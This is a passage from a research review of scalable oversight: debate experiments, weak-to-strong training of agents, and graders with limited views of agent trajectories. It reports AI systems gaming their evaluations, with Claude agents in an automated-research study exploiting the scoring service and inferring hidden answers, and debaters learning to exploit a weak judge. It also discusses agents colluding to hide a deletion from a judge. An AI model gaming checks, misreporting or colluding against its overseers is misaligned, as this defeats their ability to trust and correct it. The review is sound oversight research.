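Debate had no advantage in Michael's experiment when GPT-4 did the arguing, probably in part because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues then varied how strongly they selected arguments for persuasiveness. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did.

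The result with advisers fits the theoretical concern about rewarding an agent for what looks good to someone with a partial view. The test was mild because the researchers chose among finished arguments instead of training the advisers, and the advisers could not choose which answer to defend.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much these results depended on hiding the text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four model judges, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B, a small open model. In three of the nine tasks, Gemini had an article that the judge could not see. Every judge did best on these tasks when it was given the article. Debate came next, ahead of consultancy and no help, except that Gemma 7B did no better with debate than with no help.

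On text tasks where the judge had the same information as the experts, debate still beat consultancy, but it gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B got worse. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit in smaller tests where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including some in which the judge was a weaker model. Debate therefore helped judges who lacked information more than judges who were less capable than the debaters. That is encouraging for the supervision of agents, but the results with the full article suggest that if a trajectory is short enough for the supervisor to read and understand, showing it to them is simpler and probably better than having two models argue about it.

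Making an adviser defend the wrong answer half the time is a harsh comparison, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was correct 88 percent of the time. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They were more accurate overall than judges in debates where one side chose its answer, because the adviser was usually right. The judges in those debates were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong.

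*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. A supervisor who reads only an agent's report is in that position too. If the agent is usually right, the supervisor, like the judge, can have high average accuracy while approving most of the agent's mistakes.

### What the verified quotations did

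All three experiments had a way to verify quotations. In Michael's, the judge saw verbatim passages highlighted in yellow, and a debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn. In Khan's, an expert put a quotation between tags, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, then marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too. Kenton and colleagues used nearly the same tool as Khan.

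Khan and colleagues tested how much the quote-verification tool mattered, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. Accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, because argument gave the expert defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, an expert could make up a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of superhuman systems would have such a convenient tool.

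A verified quotation can still mislead by leaving out the rest of the story. Judges failed to get the key evidence from the adviser in 74 percent of the wrong verdicts in Khan's human consultancies and 52 percent of those in Michael's. Michael's advisers quoted more text per round than his debaters did, 402 characters against 362, so more genuine evidence did not protect the judge. In debates, an opponent could supply the missing passage, and the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to find it or use it well. This contributed to 67 percent of the wrong verdicts in Khan's debates and 46 percent in Michael's.

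### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly changed the setting instead of repeating the hidden-story design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The judges lacked expertise, but the debaters had no private document or quotation tool. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after).

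Human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, this time with a much newer model, but 57.6 percent is not far above chance on a question with two answers. Khan's human judges reached 88 percent. The gap is in the direction one would expect if verified quotations help judges, but the questions and the judges' starting beliefs were too different to attribute all of it to the quotations. Among Carro's model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

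*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge each programming or logic puzzle in full, along with a proposed solution. Adding a critic to the discussion, free to agree or disagree with the solution, helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as testimony to summarize. Five pairings are too few to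 establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that some of the gains in the hidden-story experiments came from giving the judge evidence, not from better checking.

The judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) could not see the image in question and had to rely on what models wrote about it. The paper warns that a model can lead such a judge to a false conclusion with an eloquent but invented description, and suggests giving the judge partial access to the image or finding better ways to tie arguments to visual evidence. A supervisor has the same problem when an agent describes tool results that nobody has certified.

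The models in these experiments were not trained on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues summarize two studies that did train debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI feedback. Debate may therefore weaken the incentive to please a poorly informed judge, but it does not remove it.

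### From a quoted story to a certified tool output

Michael and colleagues expected that debates about computer programs would need interpreters to run the code, and that open-ended questions would need links to web pages. For an agent, the natural counterpart of a verified quotation is a tool output that the environment certifies. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls would keep a copy of every request and response that the agent could not edit. When the agent cited a result, the software would check the citation against this copy and mark the citation as genuine or not.

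This would stop an agent from inventing a database result. It would not have caught the wrong table in the sales example, because the certificate would confirm only that the old table had no web orders after August 15, not that the agent had queried the right table.

An agent can also write some of its own evidence, whereas none of the debaters wrote the story. If the sales agent's script printed "no genuine orders removed", the environment would verify that the script printed those words, whether or not they were true. The finding that verified evidence favors the honest side therefore applies best to outputs from programs the agent did not write and cannot alter. For other outputs, the judge also needs the code that produced them.

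The stories in Michael's experiment were also shorter than a long tool session. They averaged about 6,300 tokens (word fragments), so a debater could read everything, and judges in the human debates saw only 3.5 percent of the text. Judges can evidently decide well from a small, well-chosen part of the evidence, and this may also hold for long tool sessions. The high accuracy is less likely to carry over, because honest debaters often missed the best passage even in a short story. Current models can search far longer records than GPT-4 could, which may partly make up for this.

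Some mistakes leave no passage to quote. In 26 percent of the wrong verdicts in Khan's debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. The sales agent's failure to query the new table is a similar mistake, because no single output shows that the query never ran. An opponent could prove the omission only if the system certified both that each log entry was genuine and that the log was complete.

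Unlike reading a story, a tool session can also change the thing under discussion. After the sales agent has overwritten the sales table, a second agent that opens the table will not find the missing orders and may mislead the judge by honestly confirming the first agent's totals. Debate could still work if the system recorded each call as it happened and kept a copy of the database from before the session, so that both sides had a fixed source to quote.

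Anyone can repeat the search for a quotation in a story and get the same answer, but a web search may return different pages an hour later, and an agent can't send a customer the same email again to check the first result. If a second agent gets a different result, the judge can't tell whether the first one lied or the world changed. The system can still protect against invented evidence by certifying the output during the original call, but an opponent can no longer refute a claim by looking again. Code that runs in a fixed, isolated environment is an exception. The judge may be better off with such code than with a story, because anyone can try the program on a new input, and some of the useful criticisms in Elasky's programming tasks were inputs on which the proposed solution failed.

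The advantage of debate over a single adviser (consultancy) depends most on both debaters having read the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible, even without a supporting quotation, when an informed opponent fails to refute it. If one agent ran the session and the other has read only its report, the second agent's failure to refute a claim is very weak evidence for it. The second agent can point out contradictions in the report, but it doesn't know about anything the report omits, such as a new table or deleted orders, so the judge is in nearly the same position as in consultancy.

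Giving the second agent the complete certified log would restore much of what made debate work. It could also give a critic the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues found necessary, even if critic and judge were the same model. The judge would still have to check the critic's claims against the certified outputs, especially if the two agents might cooperate to deceive it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises that possibility for advanced systems. Agents that shared a log could agree not to mention the deletion, in which case the judge would learn of it only by opening the log.

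## Experiments that train strong agents on weak supervision

Most of the hidden-text experiments measured only how well judges decided. Researchers have to train an agent to find out what it learns from a weak supervisor. A weaker model can supervise by demonstrating the task or by grading the strong agent's attempts. The theory of partial evidence concerns grading. In the most direct weak-to-strong experiment with agents, the weaker model provides demonstrations, and a program grades the attempts by checking whether the task succeeded.

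### A small agent's attempts as training data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B to produce training data for the larger Llama-2-13B. The agents acted in three simulated environments through short text commands. Each command returned a description of what happened, so it counts as a tool call.

| Environment | What the agent does | Training tasks | Test tasks | Score per task |
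|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Searches an online store, clicks through product pages and buys something that fits a request | 1,824 | 200 | 0 to 1, with partial credit |
| ScienceWorld | Moves between rooms and does elementary experiments, such as testing whether an object conducts electricity | 1,483 | 211 | 0 to 1, with partial credit |
| AlfWorld | Finds household objects and moves, cleans, heats or cools them | 3,119 | 134 | 0 or 1 |

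The training had four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tuned the small model to imitate expert trajectories.
2. The small model attempted each training task several times, with varying amounts of randomness, so that it produced both successes and failures. The environment scored every attempt.
3. The researchers merged the attempts at each task into a trajectory tree. Each node holds an observation, the agent's written reasoning and the action it took next. Two attempts share a path for as long as they take the same actions after similar observations, and they split where their actions differ.
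4. The researchers fine-tuned the large model on the tree, using either preference training or tree search.

The preference variant applies direct preference optimization to the places where the tree splits. Suppose two attempts to buy a jacket use the same search and open the same product page, but only one selects the requested size before buying. Because they match until then, the difference in their scores must come from what the agent did on that page. Two attempts picked at random could differ in dozens of ways, and the large model would find it harder to learn which difference mattered.

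The search variant uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Starting at the top of the tree, the search repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

average score so far + γ × √(log(total visits) / visits to this branch)

The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried, and γ controls how strongly. The search runs on the saved tree and takes no new actions in the environment. Once it has enough statistics, it follows the branches with the best average scores from top to bottom, and the large model learns to imitate the resulting path. Attempts in such a tree never rejoin after they split, so every complete path follows the actions of one real attempt. The search therefore in effect selects one of the small model's better attempts, although Ye and colleagues describe the path as synthesized from the best nodes.

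### How much of the gap the student recovered

Ye and colleagues compared the students with the large model trained to imitate experts. They also compared the students with ETO, in which this expert-trained model explores the tasks itself and is then trained to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones. In a third comparison, they let the expert-trained model try each test task eight times and counted only the attempt that the environment scored highest, an advantage no agent has in ordinary use. For the strong ceiling, they trained the expert-trained model further to prefer expert trajectories to its own.

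The table gives each model's average score, multiplied by 100. The last two rows apply Burns and colleagues' formula to these averages.

| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent (7B), expert-trained | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model (13B), expert-trained | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model with ETO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong model, best of eight attempts | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
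| Strong student, preference training | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Strong ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| PGR, preference training | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| PGR, tree search | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

Both students beat the weak agent in every environment. They also beat the strong model that had only imitated experts.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but parts of its text don't match its results table. According to the text, weak supervision recovered up to 39.4 percent of the ceiling model's performance, while the PGR formula gives 54 to 108 percent. The lower figure can be reproduced by replacing the weak agent's ScienceWorld score with the expert-trained strong model's (53.6) and taking the student's score (54.9) from a side experiment: (54.9 − 53.6) / (56.9 − 53.6) = 0.394. If the figure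 was calculated this way, it measures how much of the gap between expert imitation and the ceiling the student closed, which is different from PGR. The text also gives 4.3 percent as the largest gain of preference training over the weak agent, although the table shows gains of 6.1 to 14.2 points.

A PGR above 1 is possible because the strong ceiling is the score of one model trained in one particular way, not an upper limit on performance. On ScienceWorld, the ceiling model learned to act like the experts, while the student learned from attempts that earned high scores on the environment's own scale. The student can score higher than the ceiling model if the experts' behavior was not the best way to score, or if the ceiling model learned it imperfectly. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also reports a recovery of up to 102 percent on a similar measure, without any training, when a weak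 agent can hand over control to a strong one.

PGR depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. Burns and colleagues only trained their ceiling model on correct labels, so its closest counterpart here is the strong model that only imitated experts. With that model as the ceiling, the tree-search student's PGR would be 2.51 on WebShop, 1.37 on ScienceWorld and 1.90 on AlfWorld. PGR also depends on the score used. On WebShop, the success rate was 87.0 percent for the weak agent, 99.0 for the tree-search student and 96.5 for the ceiling model, which gives a PGR of 1.26. Despite its high success rate, the student's average score was 56.9, so it must often have bought products that only partly fit the request.

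Small differences between the student and the ceiling may also be due to chance. On AlfWorld's 134 tasks, the averages correspond to 60 successes for the weak agent, 77 for the tree-search student and 79 for the ceiling model. On ScienceWorld, the student's score of 58.2 came from trees built from six attempts per task. With five attempts it scored 57.6, and with seven it scored 54.9. Using the seven-attempt score would lower the PGR from 1.08 to 0.87. The student's gain over the weak agent is much larger than these variations, but there is little evidence that it surpassed the ceiling.

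The method also worked with other students. Llama-3-8B, a newer model, learned from Llama-2-13B's attempts and scored 4.5 to 8.4 points higher with tree search than after expert training alone. Ye and colleagues also report gains for a 70-billion-parameter student. In a separate experiment, they strengthened the penalty that kept the student's behavior close to the weak agent's, and the student's ScienceWorld score fell from 54.9 to 49.2. As in the original text experiments, the student did worse when training pushed it to copy its supervisor too closely.

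### A weak demonstrator with a reliable grader

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weak model's labels were the only information the student received about which answers were right. In Ye's experiment, the weak agent supplied attempts but did not judge them. The environment ranked them using a state check of what the agent had actually achieved. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, this ranking used the true return G. The open question about agents is what happens if the ranking uses the apparent return G_obs instead.

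A supervisor that sees only the final message would give both attempts to buy the jacket the same score if they ended in the same message, so the training data would not teach the student to choose the right size. If the attempt with the wrong size ended in a better-written message, the student would learn to prefer that attempt.

Tree search could make this problem worse. It looks for the branches with the highest average scores, so if the supervisor overrates some attempts, the search would tend to find them and use them as training examples for the student. The more attempts there are to choose from, the more likely the search would be to find one that is much worse than its score suggests. Choosing from more attempts does not carry this risk when the scores are accurate.

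The theorem in Ye's paper has the same limitation. It shows that the student can outperform the expert-trained strong model, given enough preference pairs and room for improvement. But it assumes that some better policy agrees with every preference in the tree, and that following the preferences more closely improves performance. Both assumptions are plausible when the environment supplies the scores. They could easily fail if the supervisor can't see important tool calls, because the best policy would then disagree with some of the preferences.

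Reliable scores also affect what the PGR means. The weak agent's 47.1 on WebShop is its average performance, but the tree-search student imitated attempts selected with the environment's help. Those attempts were probably better than the weak agent's average, so selection alone may account for some of the recovered gap. Ye and colleagues could have measured this by training the small model on the same selected attempts. They could also have built trees from the strong model's own attempts and applied the same search. If that worked equally well, the strong agent would need the accurate score but not the weaker agent. ETO comes close to this comparison because it trains the strong model on its own scored attempts. But it doesn't use the tree, so its lower scores could come from either the missing tree or the use of the strong model's attempts instead of the weak agent's.

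It is also unclear whether the student had already been trained on expert demonstrations. The results table describes the students' training as purely weak supervision. But the theoretical analysis uses the expert-trained strong model as the student's baseline, and the discussion of the side experiments also suggests that the student started from that model. The appendix does not resolve this. If the student did start there, the weak agent's attempts added 4.6 to 6.0 points with tree search, rather than the 9.8 to 17.0 points that separate the student from the weak agent. The rest of that gap would come from expert demonstrations, which a real supervisor of a superhuman agent would not have.

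Ye and colleagues still provide good evidence that, in tasks with a reliable state check, a strong agent can learn from a weaker agent's attempts and perform much better than that agent. The finding applies to cases like the flight booking, but not to the sales agent's explanation for the fall in sales.

### Agents that studied weak-to-strong training

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find better ways of training a strong model on weak labels. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion parameters) and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). The student learned to judge which of two chat replies was better, whether a solution to a math problem was right and whether a program was correct. It called no tools, so its PGR is a result about text tasks.

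Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total across all agents, and reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a scoring service, which returned a PGR.

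Several of the agents' methods used the strong model's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, using evidence such as the weak model's confidence and whether the label matched the strong model's guess before training. It then trained the strong model on the corrected labels. Like Lang and Forré's proposal, this method models when the supervisor makes mistakes. For an agent, however, the correction would depend on the strong model judging its own work honestly, and supervisors would have trouble checking that judgment if they couldn't see the tool calls behind it.

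The methods did not always transfer to the other two datasets. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The trial was narrower than The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* suggests when it describes the effect as having vanished in production. Anthropic's summary calls the method the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 0.78. They suspect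 it failed because they used too simple a way of drawing out the model's own preferences. One unsuccessful trial is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models, but it does mean that the 0.97 applies only to two small models and one kind of data.

The agents also gamed their score. Some found patterns in the math and code data that predicted the correct labels without help from the weak supervisor. Some exploited the scoring service by keeping lucky runs or by working out hidden answers from the scores it returned. On the code task, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tactics, and a limit on submissions suppressed them only when it was very strict. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It recommends that people inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results.

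Running the code gave correct labels, so it could produce a high PGR even if the student had learned nothing from its supervisor. The same could happen in a weak-to-strong experiment with a tool-using student, which may improve a great deal under a poor supervisor simply because it can find its mistakes by testing its work in the environment. Performance on new data might not reveal this. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on patterns in the math and code data also did well on math problems from a different source than the training data and on harder code problems from the same source.

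### Weak judges and partial views in agent training

Four searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that trains a strong agent on labels from a weaker judge without access to the agent's tool calls. Some studies use a small or imperfect judge, and others withhold part of the agent's work, but none does both and compares the result with a strong ceiling.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak supervisor responds to the student's current work, whereas in the experiments of Burns and colleagues it labeled a fixed dataset in advance. The student, a strong model, answers a question several times, and the weak model comments on each answer without having to solve the problem or give a verdict. A frozen copy of the strong model then reads the comment and acts as a teacher, which the student learns to imitate without seeing the comment. The method is designed for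 questions and instructions, and the critic reads the whole answer. Researchers who adapted it to agents would have to decide whether the critic receives the trajectory or only the final message.

A supervisor can also be weak at explaining what they want. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to help simulated users through conversation and tool calls. They created weak users by deleting sentences from the simulated users' replies while keeping the task and the users' knowledge the same. Every agent did worse with weak users. Under standard training, agents trained with weak users served them no better than agents trained with users who stated everything, beyond the usual variation between runs. A modified training method did help, raising one small agent's success rate with weak users to 76.8 percent, 4.8 points above a standard reinforcement learning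 method. In this study, information was missing from the agent's instructions, whereas a supervisor who sees only the agent's report lacks information about what the agent did.

Developers already train agents on the verdicts of other models when no program can check success. *Weblica* (2026) describes a training system for web agents in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decides whether the agent completed its task. GPT-4o receives the task description, the agent's actions and screenshots of the resulting pages, so it sees nearly the full trajectory. Its verdicts agreed with human evaluations 88 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors were scattered or concentrated in one kind of failure, such as a form that looks complete on the screen but never reached the server. An agent could learn to exploit concentrated errors.

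In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), small models that graded agents using structured lists of criteria matched or outperformed leading models as judges. With their feedback and a more efficient way of loading tools, an agent with 4 billion parameters achieved nearly 90 percent of a leading agent's performance. This percentage is not a PGR, and the trained agent was also small, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent is far more capable than its judge. The lists of criteria also don't help when a judge lacks information about what the agent did, though they compensate for a lack of skill.

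Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a reward model that scores the work of software agents without running tests. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. They found that a reward model that is good at picking the best of several trajectories isn't necessarily good for reinforcement learning. They therefore trained theirs to do well on other measures too, and it improved agents in both uses. Accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories would thus be an incomplete test of a weak judge, even if the judge saw everything.

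Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, used a form of feedback that is weak because each expert knows only one field. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. In their multiple-choice tasks, an expert responsible for one randomly chosen option says whether it is correct. The rejected options alone are enough to estimate a system's accuracy:

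estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here K is the number of options, and q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the option the expert had rejected. With four options and a q of 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Knowing one wrong option is less informative than knowing the correct answer, so at that accuracy an equally precise estimate would need about 3.9 times as many questions.

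Yin and colleagues used these estimates to guide an automatic search that found better-performing agent designs. The formula works because chance decides which option the expert examines, so the gaps in the experts' knowledge average out over many questions. If a supervisor never sees the tool calls, that blind spot would not average out. The experts also judged answers to multiple-choice questions, so their feedback could not cover anything else an agent had done.

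The closest thing to a judge without tool calls is R4P, a reward model from *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). R4P judges patches, the sets of code changes that software agents submit to fix a problem, by comparing several patches for the same problem. It doesn't run tests or depend on the trajectory that produced a patch. It judged 72.2 percent of patches correctly on a standard benchmark. The researchers then trained an agent based on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, using R4P's verdicts as the only reward. The agent solved 26.2 percent of its test problems on the first attempt, which they describe as a 10.0 percent improvement over the original model.

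An agent can therefore improve under a judge that makes many mistakes and doesn't read the trajectory. However, Xu and colleagues do not present R4P as weaker than the agent it trained. A patch is also much better evidence than a report, because it is the finished work and a capable judge can read every changed line. R4P's agent also worked without running code, so it had few opportunities to do damage that the judge wouldn't see. An agent with access to a live database could delete records while looking for a bug, and a judge that sees only the patch would still give it the highest score if the patch was good.

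## Experiments that vary what an agent's grader can inspect

R4P read only patches. Other researchers gave graders more to inspect and measured how much the graders' verdicts improved. A grader here is any model or program that decides whether an agent completed its task. It may read the trajectory, receive a comparison of the environment before and after the run, or operate the computer to look for evidence.

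Most of these researchers wanted the best grader they could build, so they often chose one at least as capable as the agent. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effects of limiting what a grader can inspect than about the effects of using a less capable grader. None of them tested a grader that could see only the agent's report.

### Graders that read the trajectory

A coding agent's trajectory contains the files it read, its edits, the commands it ran and their output. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 480 billion parameters, and decide whether the agent had fixed a software issue. The correct verdicts came from unit tests, which the grader could not run.

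The grader first learned to imitate GPT-5.5's explanations of why one attempt at an issue succeeded and another attempt at the same issue failed. It then judged other trajectories by itself, earning a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the unit tests and −1 when it did not. The table gives its results on 43,445 new trajectories, about two thirds of which were successes.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Successes approved | Failures rejected |
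|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The untrained model could read every trajectory in full but rejected only 51 of 14,704 failures, so full access was almost useless to a grader that lacked the skill to evaluate what it read. The trained grader made about a third fewer mistakes than one that approves everything, but it still approved 36 percent of the failures. On one of the three task sources, its accuracy was 62 percent, lower than the 68 percent that approving everything would have scored.

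This grader was much smaller than the agent, but it wasn't a weak supervisor in Burns and colleagues' sense. It was trained on correct verdicts for about 119,000 trajectories, and nobody would have such verdicts for tasks that people cannot check. Hu and Chong also left out trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens, and they note that the average on one recent benchmark is millions of tokens. They did not train an agent on the grader's verdicts.

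Agents that operate a computer through its screen leave a trajectory of screenshots, mouse and keyboard actions, and written reasoning. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several earlier grading methods that use different parts of this trajectory. Every grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were Sonnet 4.5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, working on 361 desktop tasks such as renaming a file or changing a browser setting.

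The benchmark has a test script for each task, but the scripts reject some successful runs. One script rejected a run because the agent had changed the browser's language with a command instead of using the menus. Two researchers therefore reviewed every rejected run. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the corrected results.

| What the grader could inspect | Sonnet 4.5 as agent | UI-TARS as agent |
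|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Final screenshot and last two actions | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| Last 15 screenshots, all actions and the agent's text | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| The trajectory, plus probes of the computer by a second agent | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| The trajectory, plus direct use of the computer | 92.9 | 93.4 |

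For comparison, approving all of Sonnet's runs would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The methods also give the grader different instructions, so the table does not completely isolate the effect of what the grader can see. But another method, which showed the grader the same evidence as the third row and split each task into subgoals, had accuracy within half a point of that row for both agents, a smaller difference than additional evidence made.

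The agent's own text was the exception. Graders did slightly better with it when Sonnet was the agent and slightly worse when UI-TARS was. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning. These graders could compare the text with screenshots, which a supervisor with the report-only view cannot do. The grader with the fullest recorded trajectory also became much less accurate as runs grew longer.

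### Graders that also know what changed

Screenshots may not show whether an agent changed a file, a setting or a background process, but a state check can. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what such a check adds to training. They used language models to build Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated services, such as online shops and travel sites, each with its own database. For every task, a program compares the database before and after the run.

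The researchers trained Qwen3 agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 of these tasks, using three kinds of grader. The model-only grader read the trajectory. The code-only grader checked the changes in the database and the agent's final answer. The combined grader, GPT-5, read both the trajectory and the results of the code checks.

The table gives their scores on three benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. For τ²-bench, the table gives the success rate with one attempt and with four.

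| Agent | Grader in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Model only | 51.9 | 15.7 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 32.0 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Combined | 64.5 | 22.6 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| 8B | No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 6.7 |
| 8B | Model only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
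| 8B | Code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 52.9 | 5.6 |
| 8B | Combined | 65.9 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 11.2 |
| 14B | No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| 14B | Model only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 53.6 | 8.4 |
| 14B | Combined | 70.2 | 39.0 | 57.2 | 12.3 |

Training with the combined grader produced the best agent in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for best in the other. On τ²-bench with one attempt, it raised the largest agent's score by 2.3 points, while training with either of the other graders lowered it by at least five. Training with a grader that has half the evidence can therefore leave an agent worse than no training would, at least on tasks that differ from those in training.

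Evidence of state changes alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues describe the code-only grader as an improvement over the model-only one, but it produced the better agent in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. They explain that when the simulated services fail, as they sometimes do, a program may penalize the agent for a change that never reached the database. A model that also reads the trajectory can detect that the service returned an error. The combined grader also gave credit for partly completed tasks, while the code-only grader did not, so some of the difference between them may have come from the scoring scale.

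GPT-5 was much more capable than the agents it graded, so this experiment provides little evidence about weak supervisors. The researchers also tested how consistent the combined method was by having GPT-5.1 judge 100 trajectories five times each. Pairs of verdicts on the same trajectory agreed 95.5 percent of the time. Like agreement between graders who share the same view, this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

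Software tasks allow a stricter state check because a program can run the finished code. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that records every exchange between an agent's software and the underlying model. The model trains on text from this record, but the reward can come from applying the agent's patch in a fresh environment and testing it there. Falsely logging "all tests passed" would therefore not increase the agent's reward. As with R4P, damage outside the patch would not affect the reward.

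With this system, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 0.6 to 22.6 points on a standard set of software issues, depending on which coding software it worked in. These gains reflect the whole training system, so they don't show how much better a reward based on execution is than one based on a logged summary.

### Graders that act for themselves

The last row of the screenshot comparison is VAGEN, the grader that Cui and colleagues designed. It works in up to three stages.

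1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions. If the evidence is clear, VAGEN gives its verdict.
2. Otherwise, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If these don't settle the matter, it runs commands or clicks through the interface to inspect files, settings and web pages.

VAGEN was more accurate than the best trajectory reader, by 8.2 points when the agent was Sonnet and by 6.7 points when it was UI-TARS. The improvement was larger for approvals of failed runs, the mistakes that matter most in training. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that, with Sonnet as the agent, the best trajectory reader approved nearly a quarter of the failed runs, while VAGEN approved about one in nine.

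The researchers removed VAGEN's tools to find out where the gain came from. They used the uncorrected test scripts for this comparison, so all the scores are lower than the earlier ones.

| Grader | Sonnet 4.5 as agent | UI-TARS as agent |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| Without commands and code | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| Without earlier screenshots | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Without use of the interface | 79.4 | 80.9 |
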